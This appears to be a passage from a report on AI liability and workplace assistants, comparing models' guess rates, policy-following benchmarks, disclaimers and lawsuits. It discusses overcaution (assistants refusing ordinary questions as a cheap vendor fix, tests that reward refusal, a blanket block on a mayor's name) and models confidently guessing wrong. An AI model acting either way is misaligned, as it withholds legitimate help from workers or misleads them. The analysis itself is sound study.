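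A model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess, so the guess rate alone does not show how many wrong answers a worker will get. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which in effect subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. This makes it possible to estimate the figures that it does not state directly:

| Model | Correct answers | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
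| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, and Argon gives the fewest wrong answers. Which would prevent more violations depends on what workers do when the assistant has no answer. A payroll clerk who then looks up the deadline is safer with Argon, but one who guesses might be safer with Fable. The questions are hard factual ones, so an office assistant with the right documents should do much better.

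The large differences between models are not evidence that liability makes assistants safer. The three vendors operate under much the same laws, and the published terms of at least two protect the vendor in similar ways, so liability is unlikely to explain why one model has a guessing rate of 4% and another 59%. The results do show that a vendor can build a capable model that rarely guesses, which an employer could cite to argue that a safer design was possible.

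Buyers may not notice how often a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking despite its 59% guess rate. Avoiding guesses accounts for only 5% of the ranking's score (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so cutting Astra's rate to 4% would add just under three points. That would still be worth something to OpenAI, since the next two models were one point apart. But a buyer who sees only the ranking cannot tell a careful model from one that guesses. Prices don't help much either. Of the four models whose cost per task Artificial Analysis compared in October, the cheapest and the most expensive both had a 50% guess rate.

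The figures are also easy to misread. Carbon's guess rate falls from 11% at high effort to 4% at medium effort. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the lower figure as the rate at which Carbon hallucinates on factual questions. The 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Carbon did not get right, but a reader could conclude that Carbon gets about 96% of answers right.

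Vendors' own figures can be even harder to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed this to 2%, and restored 4.2% by the next day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI said its corrections were meant to give users a meaningful comparison. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the company had published "barely any details" of the test, not even the number of questions. On Artificial Analysis' test, the same model guessed at a rate of 50%. The two tests measure different things, but few buyers could tell which figure matters for their office.

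Prices and reputation can therefore partly substitute for liability, mainly for large employers that can run their own tests. They help the café owner much less.

### What a safer assistant would do

In the case of the buyer and the £200 hamper, her company's assistant could help prevent a violation by:

- quoting the sentence in the gift policy that sets the limit, with a link to it
- admitting that it cannot find the policy, or does not know which version is current
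- warning her about the limit even if she only asked for help with a thank-you note
- telling her whom to ask, such as the compliance officer
- keeping a record of her question, its answer and the documents it used.

A quotation or source helps only if it is genuine. Voss cites research by the marketing firm First Page Sage, which found that the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got their sources wrong more often than their answers. The link to the policy is therefore as important as the quotation.

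Vendors publish rules that call for several of these behaviours. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rank a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, worse than no answer. On legal, medical and financial questions, they say the model should give useful information, be clear about its limits and recommend a professional when appropriate. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should express no more and no less confidence than it has, and should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. But these documents state aims, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% guess rate suggests that OpenAI has not yet trained its models to follow its ranking reliably.

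#### Tests with company policies

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested how well assistants follow an organisation's rules. They invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them and had nine AI models act as the companies' chatbots. Each of the 900 test questions involved at least two rules. For example, one rule might allow the chatbot to describe products while another forbids personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, the chatbot should describe the food without advising on the illness.

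Five of the models were also tested on the same rules one at a time. They made errors in 2% to 4% of those cases, compared with 16% to 49% when they had to apply the rules together. Some wrong answers were too lax and others too strict. The models did worst on questions that encouraged them to answer before making a check that a rule required, with errors in 55% of cases.

Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult combinations, so these are not everyday error rates. When they had an AI write questions from the rules without their method, the error rate was only about 4%. However, the software that marked the answers missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

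The problem occurs in real organizations as well as invented companies. Of 1,000 real conversations with deployed chatbots, 48% involved more than one policy, and errors were about three times as common in those. The researchers also put 30 difficult questions to each of three American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. These chatbots all serve the public, but a staff assistant does the same kind of task when it has to combine a gift policy with anti-bribery rules. The vendor could train the model to combine policies better, or the employer could merge the two policies into one page, which may be cheaper.

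The vendor cannot prevent some violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes requests that look normal to an AI agent but break company policy because of a fact the agent cannot see, such as who a document's recipient is. A better model would not solve this unless the employer also gave it the missing information.

An employer's own instructions can also cause violations. *HireWatch* (2026) gave AI models and human HR professionals hiring tasks covered by American employment law. When the task included a company policy memo that put pressure on them, the professionals' average rate of non-compliance rose from 1.2% to 11.6%, and the most vulnerable models did worse. With a strong instruction to obey the law, the professionals' rate was 1.9%. The groups were small, with 36 to 41 people each, but the effect was large. In this case the employer is plainly the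 cheapest cost avoider, since a reminder costs it almost nothing and it could also have written a better memo.

Test scores need careful reading too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a question from an existing test about who, other than a colleague or a union representative, may accompany an employee to a grievance meeting. The stored answer includes both, so an assistant that answered correctly could lose marks.

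### How liability can backfire

A general disclaimer doesn't show a worker which answers to check, but adding one is a vendor's cheapest response to a lawsuit. Even so, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) that the share of language models' medical answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. Vendors may have worried more about annoying users than about being sued, or they may have relied on the warnings in their terms of service.

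Needless refusals could be a more expensive problem. In the invented example, suppose the vendor bears half the loss and can halve the bad answers for free by making the assistant refuse 500,000 ordinary questions. If each refusal takes five minutes of a worker's time, worth $2.50, employers lose $1.25 million and the total cost is $3.75 million. The proper fix would bring the total to $3.5 million, but the vendor would prefer the refusals because they save it the $1 million cost of the fix, and only the risk of losing customers might deter it.

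Refusals can help a violation continue. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Its examples of poor responses offer sympathy or state that workplace policies exist for good reasons, but never address whether the rule in question deserves to be followed. If a manager has unlawfully forbidden staff to contact a safety regulator, an assistant that answers this way helps the manager.

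Tests can discourage overcaution if they penalise refusals of proper requests as well as bad advice. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) counts such refusals as one of its six kinds of violation. *DiscernBench* (2026) distinguishes between cooperating, refusing and escalating, so an agent can pass a doubtful request to someone else instead of rejecting it. By contrast, the correct decision in all 600 test cases of *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) is "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review", and 453 of the cases require human review. An overcautious assistant would therefore do fairly well on this test, although in a real office it would often send staff to the compliance department unnecessarily.

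Liability can lead professionals to take wasteful precautions, as it appears to have done in medicine. In a 2005 survey of 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. The doctors had an interest in complaining about liability, so the true figure may be lower.

The office equivalent is an approval step that prevents nothing. An employer can check whether a supervisor is really reviewing recommendations by counting how many she rejects. If one in 1,000 is wrong, as in the invented example, a supervisor who reviews 20,000 a year will see about 20 bad ones. If she has never rejected any, her approval only gives the company someone to blame.

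Blaming workers can also keep vendors and employers from getting information they need. In the invented example, workers catch 500 bad answers a year before any harm occurs. If workers report these answers, the vendor can learn which questions its assistant gets wrong. Workers who fear discipline for using AI are more likely to keep quiet, or to use a personal account that leaves the employer no record. Deloitte's survey found that some UK workers use banned or unwelcome tools, but it does not show that fear of blame makes them hide their use. Experience in aviation suggests that staff report more when it is safe to do so.

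### Evidence that liability changed a product

Little direct evidence shows that liability has made an assistant's advice to workers safer. The clearest product changes followed other kinds of harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In October, Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits from families, said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its character chatbots. But the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into both companies that September, and the press and politicians were also demanding changes, so it is impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

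In another case, the threat of liability probably led to a crude fix. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said that he had been to prison for bribery. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write his name. This prevented it from repeating the false claim, but also from making any true statement that named him.

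Court rulings may have more effect as they accumulate. According to Voss, a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries, treating them as Google's own. Voss expects such rulings to force developers to detect errors, but reports no change by Google in response.

OpenAI and Microsoft make safeguards a condition of their copyright indemnities, but neither has accepted similar responsibility for wrong answers. This is consistent with vendors taking more precautions against losses they have to pay for. But software can detect copied text more easily than bad advice, which may explain part of the difference.

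Nguyen and colleagues predict that joint and several liability would lead AI companies to invest more in safer models and in insurance, and they think this would justify some delay for smaller developers. Their experiment tested jurors, so it provides no evidence of how companies would react. Insurers might strengthen the effect by charging careful vendors less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can regulate a company this way only to the extent that the company is liable. A vendor with a low liability cap has little need for such insurance.

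The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, will allow a better test because they cover injuries but not purely financial losses. Researchers could ask each new model the same questions about machine safety and tax deadlines. If the advice on machine safety only began to improve faster than the advice on tax deadlines after that date, liability would be a plausible reason.
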